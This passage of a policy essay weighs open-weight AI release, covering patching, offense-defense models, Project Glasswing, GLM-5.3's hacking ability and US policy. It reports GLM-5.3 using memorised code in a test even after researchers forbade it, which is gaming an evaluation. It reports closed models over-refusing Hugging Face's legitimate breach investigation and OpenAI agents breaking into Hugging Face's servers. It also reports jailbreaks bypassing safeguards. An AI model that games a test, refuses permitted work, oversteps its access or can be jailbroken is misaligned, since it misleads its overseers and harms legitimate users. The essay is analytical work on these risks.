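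Governments could still order cloud providers to stop hosting a published model, or forbid businesses to use it. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese open models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, an American start-up's improved version, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The article opposes such bans and argues that prosecutors should pursue harmful conduct instead. Prosecution is possible whichever model a criminal uses, but it usually happens after the harm.

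A government can also stop the next release. China proposed new export controls on AI in October 2026, and Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, read them as a sign that Beijing wants to be able to close off its open models but does not want to do so yet. According to Just Security, requiring American developers to check who downloads their models would end open access as people now understand it and would do little about misuse at home. Neither measure would affect the copies of Kimi, Qwen or Llama that people already have.

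### Flaws users want fixed and flaws they want to keep

A repaired version can serve as a patch when the flaw hurts the model's users, because they have a reason to switch. Someone who asks a model for medical advice wants a version that gives better advice. But a fraudster has every reason to keep a model that helps write fraudulent messages, and the old copy stays unchanged unless the fraudster replaces it.

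Suppose 1,000 people use an open-weight model, ten of them for fraud. The developer then publishes a version that corrects the model's bad medical advice and no longer helps with fraud. The other 990 users switch to it, but the ten fraudsters keep the old version. If the bad medical advice had harmed all users equally, the new version ends 99% of that harm and none of the fraud. The share of users who adopt a fix can therefore be a very poor guide to how much harm it prevents.

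This distinction largely matches the one Zuckerberg drew between unintentional and intentional harm in his 2024 letter. His claim that scrutiny makes open models safer is much more plausible for unintentional harm, where users and developers usually want the same thing, than for intentional harm, where it has little force.

The match isn't perfect, because some unintentional harms affect people other than the user. An employer whose model rates job applicants unfairly may not notice, and may have little reason to pay for an upgrade if it does. Users may also like a flaw that harms them. Some people may have enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery, and if they could have kept the flawed update on their own computers, those most attached to it might have been the most at risk. And if a model could copy itself or act against its owner's wishes, even a few old copies might cause a serious accident.

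An attacker may also target somebody else's copy, for example by tricking a bank's assistant into revealing customer data. The bank wants the repair, and a new version works as a patch once the bank installs it. The attacker can practise on a downloaded copy, but some of the tricks will no longer work on the bank's model.

How quickly people move to new versions therefore matters, but there seem to be no systematic data on it. Casper and colleagues explain that people use open-weight models in such a spread-out way that researchers struggle to track it. The download figure for ckpt's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows continuing demand more than two years after the model's release, but not who wanted it or why. Heartbleed is a rough comparison, because many operators were slow to install even a patch that protected them. A new AI model may spread faster than a security patch because it brings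 new abilities, or more slowly because people have built products around the old one.

### Anderson's example without patches

Anderson argues that openness helps testers and attackers equally, but this assumes that someone fixes each flaw immediately. His formula also extends to the case where the fixes never reach the attacker's copy, though the extension below is not his and its numbers are only illustrative.

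As before, take K = 100, t = 1,000 hours of testing before release, and λ = 10, so that people with full access search ten times as fast. At release, an attacker finds

λK/t = 10 × 100/1,000 = 1 flaw an hour.

The public now tests the model for n hours with the same access. If every repair reaches the attacker's copy, the attacker's rate falls to

λK/(t + λn).

After 900 hours the rate is 0.1 flaws an hour, the same as in Anderson's tie. If no repair reaches the copy, it still contains every flaw it had at release, and the calculation no longer depends on n.

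| Hours of public testing | Attacker's rate if repairs arrive | Attacker's rate if none arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 an hour | 1 an hour |
| 900 | 0.1 an hour | 1 an hour |
| 9,900 | 0.01 an hour | 1 an hour |

Public testing can help the attacker. The testers' discoveries over the first 900 hours add up to K × ln(10), or about 230 flaws. The developer can remove them all from the next version, but they remain usable in the old one. If the testers publish their findings, an attacker can exploit these flaws without having to search for them.

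The size of the effect depends on λ. This may be small for models, since the auditing experiments suggest that access to the weights speeds up a search much less than access to source code does. With λ = 1, the attacker's rate would start at 0.1 an hour instead of 1. But it would stay at 0.1 without repairs, while 9,000 hours of public testing would bring it down to 0.01 in a copy that received them.

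The calculation may also overstate the difficulty of the attacker's task. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the built-in safeguards, so an attacker may not need to find a flaw in those safeguards.

### What advocates can reply

Advocates can answer that public testing still improves the next model. The Stable Diffusion case partly supports them, since Thiel's findings led LAION to clean its dataset, and developers who train on the new version will avoid the links it removed. Tse and colleagues mention research suggesting that openness helps people find and patch flaws sooner, but add that this depends on the skills and coordination to act on those flaws. These benefits are real, but they go to people who use the next model.

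Defenders can also repair the things a model might attack. Krikorian reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release of the browser after using Claude Mythos Preview to find them. Once a user has installed that release, an attacker's old model can no longer exploit those bugs, even if it follows every instruction. But the work is slow. By late May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and their maintainers had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. This approach also works only when the target can be repaired, so it doesn't protect a child whose photograph someone has turned into an abusive image.

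Old models also fall behind. A model that could break into a well-defended network in 2026 may be useless against the same network two years later, when its owners have used better models to secure it. For such harms, the danger of an irreversible release declines with time. Other harms depend only on what the model itself can do. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is several generations out of date, according to Comfy-Org, but it can still produce the images that made Thiel want it withdrawn. A model can also become more capable after release. By early 2025, for instance, developers could cheaply teach existing models to reason at length before answering, which nobody could do with Llama 3.1 405B when Meta published it in July 2024. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release therefore has to consider what people may be able to add to it later.

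Some people value the fact that released weights cannot be recalled. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, because a company can change or withdraw a service at any time. It also accepts that open weights help criminals by removing any gatekeeper. In the June shutdown, for example, Anthropic's customers lost access to both models because of a letter the government had not published, and Krikorian complains that nobody outside could review the evidence behind it. A hospital or small business with its own copy of GLM-5.2 could have kept working.

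Finally, the weights of closed models can leak too. If someone stole Claude's weights and posted them online, Anthropic could not recall them any more than OpenAI can recall gpt-oss-120b. But a theft may never happen, and a thief may keep the weights secret, whereas publication gives them to everyone from the first day. The developer of a closed model can still respond to a flaw as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, provided the weights have not leaked.

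## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Once an attacker has downloaded a model, nobody can repair that copy, so open release can make people safer only if defenders protect whatever the attacker might use it against. Zuckerberg expects governments and large institutions to manage this because they have more computing power than criminals. Two papers on attack and defence that predate his letter help show when he is likely to be right. A series of events in computer security tested this idea in 2026.

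### When publication favours defence

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) whether publishing AI research does more to enable misuse or to help prevent it. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Defenders' gain depends on the same two factors, but they also need the resources to look for a solution, a solution that works, and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

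These conditions often hold in computer security. When a researcher publishes a flaw, the software's maker can usually write a patch and send it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers took their ideas about disclosure from computer security and can't assume that publication will also favour defence in AI. For example, a criminal who imitates a relative's voice on the phone exploits the victim's trust, which a software patch can't fix.

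The paper is about publishing research, which a reader has to understand before using, whereas a capable model can do much of the work for its user. Publishing weights therefore helps unskilled people on both sides, such as an overworked technician at a small hospital and an inexperienced criminal. It also makes the biggest difference to people who could not have got the ability any other way. An intelligence service may be able to steal a model or pay for its own, but a small gang can't, and small actors like the gang are the ones Zuckerberg expects large institutions to restrain.

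### More investment on both sides

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in a conflict. Giving everyone a better AI model is roughly like increasing both sides' investment. In their simple models of ground invasions and computer attacks, extra investment favours attackers when both sides invest little, and defenders when both invest a lot.

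A stripped-down version of the computer case shows why. (The simplification is not theirs, and the numbers are only illustrative.) Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability p, and a defender finds and fixes each one with probability q, independently of the attacker. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it, so the chance of having at least one usable flaw is

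1 − (1 − p(1 − q))ᴺ.

With ten flaws and two equally good sides, the results are as follows.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance of a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

As everyone's tools improve, this program becomes less safe until each side finds half of the flaws, and safer after that. Nobody knows what share of the flaws each side finds in real software. AI tools found decades-old flaws in OpenSSL and OpenBSD, which suggests that defenders of even well-maintained programs were still far from finding nearly all of them.

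Zuckerberg argues that the two sides won't be equal. If the attacker finds 10% of the flaws and a defender with far more computing power finds 90%, the attacker's chance of success falls from 61% to about 10%. In this case, the side with more computing power does hold the other in check. But this result requires the system to have few flaws. With 1,000 flaws, the attacker has a better than 99.9% chance of finding one that works against the same defender. This illustrates Andrea Miotti's objection that an attacker has to succeed only once.

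The result also depends on whether people install the defender's fixes. If the owners of the ten-flaw program install only half of them, q falls to 45% and the attacker's chance rises from 10% to 43%. A government may have a great deal of computing power but use none of it on the software in a town's waterworks, and it usually can't install the fixes there itself. The formula also leaves out time, so it doesn't count the six months of exposure when a defender finds a flaw in May and fixes it in November.

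The formula may understate how well defenders do, because it assumes that the two sides search independently. People who use the same model will probably tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who runs it for longer than the attacker would find most of what the attacker finds, even in a program with many flaws. This is a good reason for defenders to have whatever model the attackers have. The overlap doesn't help against an attacker with a different model, or when the fixes arrive late.

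### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, describing it as the first model that could independently build sophisticated, working attacks on software. The company expected other models to catch up soon, so it kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software first.

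According to the progress report in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

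Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May, people, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14%.

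The number is low partly because many reports were still recent, and software companies customarily allow 90 days between discovering a flaw and publishing it. Anthropic may also have missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But it acknowledges that it was adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much. Some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, presumably not counting those still unpatched.

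Companies that repair their own code can move much faster because they don't have to persuade an outside volunteer to read a report and write the fix. Anthropic's customers used a less capable public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier, who signed the Mozilla statement, calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and objects that Anthropic asked people to trust its figures while withholding the details. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. His complaint about secrecy is fair, although publishing the details of unpatched flaws would have put users in danger. His view of the model is harder to accept, because the UK's AISI, which sells no models, counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen since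 it began testing in 2023.

Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The expansion still left out almost everyone who runs a website, a factory or a school network. Many of them would benefit when a partner repaired software they used, but they could not use the model to search their own systems.

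### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks and published them at the end of August, about five months after Project Glasswing began.

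Z.ai also argued that the model could help defenders. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old. Z.ai also reported that the model scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, but lower than Western models on other security and coding tests.

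In its assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, and put it about four months behind the leading American models on a combination of cyber tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview in attackers' hands "have now arrived".

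Anthropic based this partly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference could easily be due to chance. On Anthropic's own harder test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks. Both its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed all of them.

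CAISI's comparison is more cautious because it combines several tests and measures GLM-5.3 against the best American models of September, including some that only approved users could run. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test, but that model had been announced in April. Anthropic said its results broadly agreed with CAISI's.

Fasano and colleagues also reported that their simulated attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same methods failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a report that a cheaper rival is dangerous suits its business. But its staff also acknowledged that the model's abilities could help defenders. Z.ai had published high scores for the same abilities, so the companies disagree much more about whether Z.ai should have released the model than about what the model can do.

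Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks with several stages that depended on one another. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

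Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a test of finding flaws researchers had planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. It had apparently learned the original code in training, so it could notice what had changed. In separate tests, the model did this even after the researchers had forbidden it. Such tests may overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar code. However, Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so memory may inflate the scores of all these models without changing their order much.

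*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that the sequence gives each side of the debate an argument. Advocates of openness can point out that keeping Mythos Preview closed did not stop similar abilities from reaching the public within half a year. Their opponents can reply that defenders had those months only because Anthropic had not published the weights in April. Project Glasswing is therefore much better evidence for giving defenders a head start, as Zuckerberg proposes in his 2026 essay, than for giving everyone similar access, as he proposed two years earlier.

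### What a few months are worth

AISI had estimated the length of such a head start before GLM-5.3 came out. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

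The estimated lag is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also had nobody defending them, so a model that succeeds there may fail against a well-run company. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with the shorter figure for that model. For GLM-5.3, CAISI estimated four months, while Barry estimated six to seven using Epoch AI's index. The range has hardly changed with the newer model, and even the longer lag gives defenders little time.

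How much good the time does depends on how fast they work. As an illustration, suppose that defenders know about a stock of flaws and that the number still unrepaired halves every h months. After a head start of m months, the share still open is

2^(−m/h).

| Time to halve the open flaws (h) | Open after 4 months | Open after 5 months | Open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 18% | 9% |
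| 6 months | 63% | 56% | 45% |
| 12 months | 79% | 75% | 67% |

Project Glasswing had about five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. After five months, defenders who halve their open flaws every two months would still have 18% of them open, and defenders who take a year to halve them would have 75%. Faster repair matters more here than a longer head start. Shortening the halving time from twelve months to two reduces the share still open after five months by more than three-quarters, whereas extending the head start from four months to seven reduces it from 79% to 67% for the slow defenders.

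No single value of h fits every defender. A software company that scans and repairs its own product may have an h close to two months, while a volunteer project with hundreds of unread reports, or a factory that can't stop its machines for an update, may have one of more than a year. The example also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime. If there were 1,000 flaws at the start, even the fast defenders would have about 180 left, and an attacker needs only one.

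Security fixes can even help attackers for a while. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix before Mozilla sends it to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay. Using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, the model produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. The attacks would have let an attacker read files and steal saved passwords from the computer of anyone who opened a web page containing them. The model worked on its own, using about $1,000 of computing.

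Attackers were already exploiting slow patching when Anderson wrote. Ament and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI has made it cheap to attack even between the publication of a fix and the point when users can install it. A good defender such as Mozilla can shorten this gap by publishing and shipping fixes at nearly the same time. But when an open-source project repairs flaws faster than it can deliver the fixes, it shows attackers with a model like GLM-5.3 where to find flaws that users can't yet patch.

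### What defenders get from open weights

The strongest case for openness comes from Hugging Face's response after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. When the company tried to analyse what the agents had left behind, advanced closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked the attempt. Their safeguards had misclassified the investigation as an attack, according to CBS News. Hugging Face then used open-weight models to help with the investigation.

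Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing. For example, someone may ask what a piece of malicious code does in order to stop it or to copy it. A provider that cannot tell the two apart has to refuse some honest requests or allow some dishonest ones. With an open-weight model, the defender rather than the provider can decide which requests to allow. A company investigating a break-in can also run the model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send incident records containing customer data to another firm.

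Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is a partial answer. It lets approved security professionals use the company's models without some of the safeguards. A company that had already joined could probably have avoided Hugging Face's difficulty. But most organisations don't expect an attack, and one already under attack has no time to wait for approval. A government or company could also exclude defenders it distrusts or has never heard of.

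Hugging Face has an interest in this story because its business depends on people sharing open models. Its investigators needed a capable model that would not refuse, and the ones already published in July, before GLM-5.3 existed, were good enough. Their experience is a good reason to keep such models available, but it doesn't show that publishing a much stronger model would have helped them more than it helped attackers.

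Cost also matters to defenders with small budgets. AISI estimates that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek got less far. A school that could not afford months of scanning with a leading closed model might afford it with an open one. But criminals save the same money and have more reason to spend it, since they make a living from flaws that schools seldom employ anyone to look for.

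Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that privacy may matter more to criminals than having the most capable model. Cybercrime already has specialists who sell access to networks, handle payments and trade in attack tools. Few of these businesses depend on one very hard task, so a model that is reasonably good at many tasks and can be run privately could help them more than a better one they can't use. If Saxe is right, a lag of several months on the hardest tasks protects defenders less than it appears to, because an older model may be enough for most crimes.

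Lawfare instead concludes from the spread of these models that keeping dangerous ones from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing public and private systems. Governments should do that work whether or not companies publish their weights, since attackers will eventually have capable models anyway. But when attackers get them still matters, because a hospital that needs a year to replace a vulnerable system would be much better off if attackers had to wait that year.

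### Amodei's reply and the case of biology

Amodei answered the Microsoft letter in July, a few days after it appeared and before the release of GLM-5.3. Writing for Anthropic, he said the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and didn't want one. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

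His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, a danger that is the same whether or not weights are open. His second is misuse for computer or biological attacks, a risk he thinks open weights may increase. He wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

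Amodei rejects the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The opposite seems at least as likely to him. His main example is biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with easily obtained materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

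The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open-weight models to protect its business from cheaper competitors. The limits on chips and distillation would hold back some of those competitors. But Amodei rejects the measure that would help Anthropic most directly, and whether the biological argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it.

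The conditions that Shevlane and Dafoe set out show how much the two fields differ.

| | Computer attacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get the ability anyway? | Many could within months, as other models catch up | Some states could; most small groups could not |
| Can they apply it? | A model can do most of the work itself | They also need materials, equipment and practical skill |
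| Can defenders find a remedy? | Usually, by changing the code | Sometimes, after research and trials |
| How does it reach people? | Over the internet, if owners install it | Through factories and clinics, if people accept it |

Covid-19 illustrates the last two rows. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first vaccines won emergency approval that December. Development was fast, but many countries waited well into 2021 or longer for enough doses. By the same calculation as in the head-start example, if it took three years to halve the number of people without protection, five months' notice would leave about 91% of them exposed. Zuckerberg's claim that those with more computing power will check those with less is weakest here, because computing power can help to design a vaccine but can't manufacture or inject the doses.

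Advocates have several replies. The second row of the table favours defence, because an attacker with good instructions still has to succeed in a laboratory, where a model can't do the work alone. Governments can restrict the sale of dangerous genetic material. Better ventilation and good masks protect people against many diseases, including new ones, so defenders don't always have to wait for a vaccine. Howard also counts on help from outside experts with full access to the best models.

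These are good reasons to doubt that a capable model would lead straight to a pandemic, but most of them don't support publishing its weights. Controls on genetic material and better ventilation work just as well if the model stays closed, and a developer can give vaccine researchers access without giving it to everyone. Howard's argument does depend on wide access, but only to the extent that keeping the model closed would shut out useful experts.

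### Evidence of uplift

Marginal risk depends on uplift, the improvement in what people can do with a model compared with what they could do without it, for example with an ordinary internet search. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare similar people with and without the model, and few 2026 tests do this.

There is good evidence that computer attacks using AI can cost little. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. According to Kumari, a researcher spent 20 minutes on it, the model worked for eight hours, and the computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. An expert might have needed much longer without the model. But the researchers were professionals who knew what to ask for and could recognise a useful answer, so the experiment doesn't show how far a beginner would have got. None of these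 laboratory tests measured attacks on real victims.

Evidence on biology is weaker. Mindgard reported in 2026 that it had got the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to produce instructions for chemical and other weapons. That shows a failure of the model's safeguards, but the instructions might be wrong, already available elsewhere, or useless to someone without training. Anthropic has banned accounts for possible work on biological weapons, which shows that some people try to use AI in this way, but not that the model made them more capable.

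*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus, after being randomly assigned to a group that could use AI models or one that had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the central series of tasks, so the models made no measurable difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but those differences could have been due to chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest effect. The participants also used mid-2025 models, which were considerably less capable than the open-weight models available by the end of 2026.

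## Open release compared with the alternatives

The biology trial compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The last premise in the case for openness, that the alternatives are less safe, needs the same kind of comparison. Advocates have to say what attackers would use if a developer kept its weights private, and what might go wrong inside that company.

### Marginal risk in six steps

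Zuckerberg's question about a quick Google search concerned marginal risk, the harm that a release adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

The second term is the difficult one because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had not published the model.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the difference. Most of the team were academics, but some worked at Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which all favour open release. One of the paper's examples is an attacker who uses a model to find flaws in software. The last column below applies the same steps to GLM-5.3, which came out more than two years after the paper.

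| Step | Finding flaws in software, early 2024 | The release of GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups and states search for flaws automatically | The same people, with a model that does more of the work |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have automated search tools and need only one flaw | They can also download GLM-5.2 and similar models |
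| 3. Existing defences | Layers of protection, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting flaws | The same, plus the repairs from Project Glasswing |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use of an open model | Working attacks in laboratory tests |
| 5. Ease of defence | Models improve defenders' tools, and defenders know their own systems | Models find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them |
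| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in them | Defenders' lead is only a few months, and many repair slowly |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the marginal risk was low, but warned that this depended on the assumptions in the sixth step. Those assumptions now look much weaker. Even in 2024, they judged the marginal risk considerable and hard to defend against in their second example, sexual images made of others without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop and simple face-swapping programs, but open image models could be fine-tuned on a particular person and ran on a phone or laptop.

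How much an open release adds also depends on the baseline, which should be what the same person could otherwise have obtained. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at attacking the Chrome browser, but Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public. Without GLM-5.3, an ordinary criminal could have downloaded only weaker models such as GLM-5.2, so a comparison with Mythos Preview would understate what publishing GLM-5.3 added. The baseline may also include closed models, because people sometimes get past their safeguards, and Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that a closed release is safe.

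OpenAI made such a comparison before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on tests of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Two open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, performed about as well. OpenAI concluded that its release could add new biological capabilities, and went ahead. The scores of the two open-weight models are the better argument for that decision, because anyone could already download those models. Comparing gpt-oss-120b with the closed model shows how capable it was, but is little help in judging how much its release added.

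Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the framework's six steps. Those studies may still be correct, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the risk. The framework covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of, and it doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits, so a developer can complete all six steps and still not know whether to publish.

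### American policy since 2024

The US government used this kind of reasoning in July 2024, the month of Zuckerberg's letter. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict those then available. NTIA (2024) wanted officials to collect evidence, set thresholds for changing course, and act if a model crossed them, possibly by restricting access. The agency based its conclusion on marginal risk, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It also said that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

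The Trump administration moved from tolerating open models to promoting them. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, according to FedScoop, said America needed "leading open models founded on American values" because such models could become global standards.

After Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, US officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of Chinese open models. They dropped these ideas for the time being after technology companies objected, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. In public, OpenAI signed the Microsoft letter defending open weights, and Amodei denied that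 Anthropic had ever sought a ban.

In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that on 4 August the White House told companies the programme would not cover open-weight models. This spares small developers some trouble, but it exempts the models for which testing before release matters most, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards. CAISI still examines some of them once they are public, but it published its assessment of GLM-5.3 more than two weeks after Z.ai had published the weights.

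In late November, the White House still described its policy as "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives wanted to stop federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese ones. The administration was considering a milder measure requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). It had acted more firmly on hardware, with a rule of 16 November that restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The rule may delay future Chinese models, open or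 closed, but does not affect those already published.

The policy may not last. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect much more scrutiny of AI companies, though they say its form is unclear. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was already urging lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models.

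### Small additions accumulate

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the scientific evidence, described a broad consensus for judging openness by marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still presents this as one useful approach, but objects that each release can look acceptable on its own while the total risk grows substantially.

As an illustration, suppose that a series of 20 releases each add 2% to the level of risk left by the one before. The final level is

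1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49

times the original, an increase of about 49%. After 35 releases the risk would have doubled. A reviewer who compares each model with the previous one never sees an increase of more than 2%, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. To notice the change, somebody has to compare the latest model with a fixed point in the past.

The result depends on what happens between releases. If better defences reduced the risk by 2% after each release, it would end slightly below where it started. The added risks may also overlap. Twenty models of similar ability give an attacker little that the first did not, so the objection applies mainly when each release is more capable than the last. That has been the usual pattern among leading open-weight models since 2024. Closed models with weak safeguards can also add to the total risk.

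Tse and colleagues accept the objection and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. But their framework partly works against this advice, because it requires less testing the further a model falls below the best closed models. As closed models improve, a model that would once have needed the strictest tests can qualify for the lightest, even though it is no less dangerous and defenders may not have kept up.

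### Theft, switches and shared flaws

Keeping weights private works as a safety strategy only as long as nobody steals them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls closed models attractive targets because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than open ones. It cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some companies have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while others have made no public commitment. As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed, though both thieves and victims have reasons not to disclose one.

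Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, considers leaks of closed models a greater danger than open releases. He points out that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, which one person with access and the wrong goals could copy. Developers publish open models, by contrast, after testing them and after similarly capable models have been available as services for some time.

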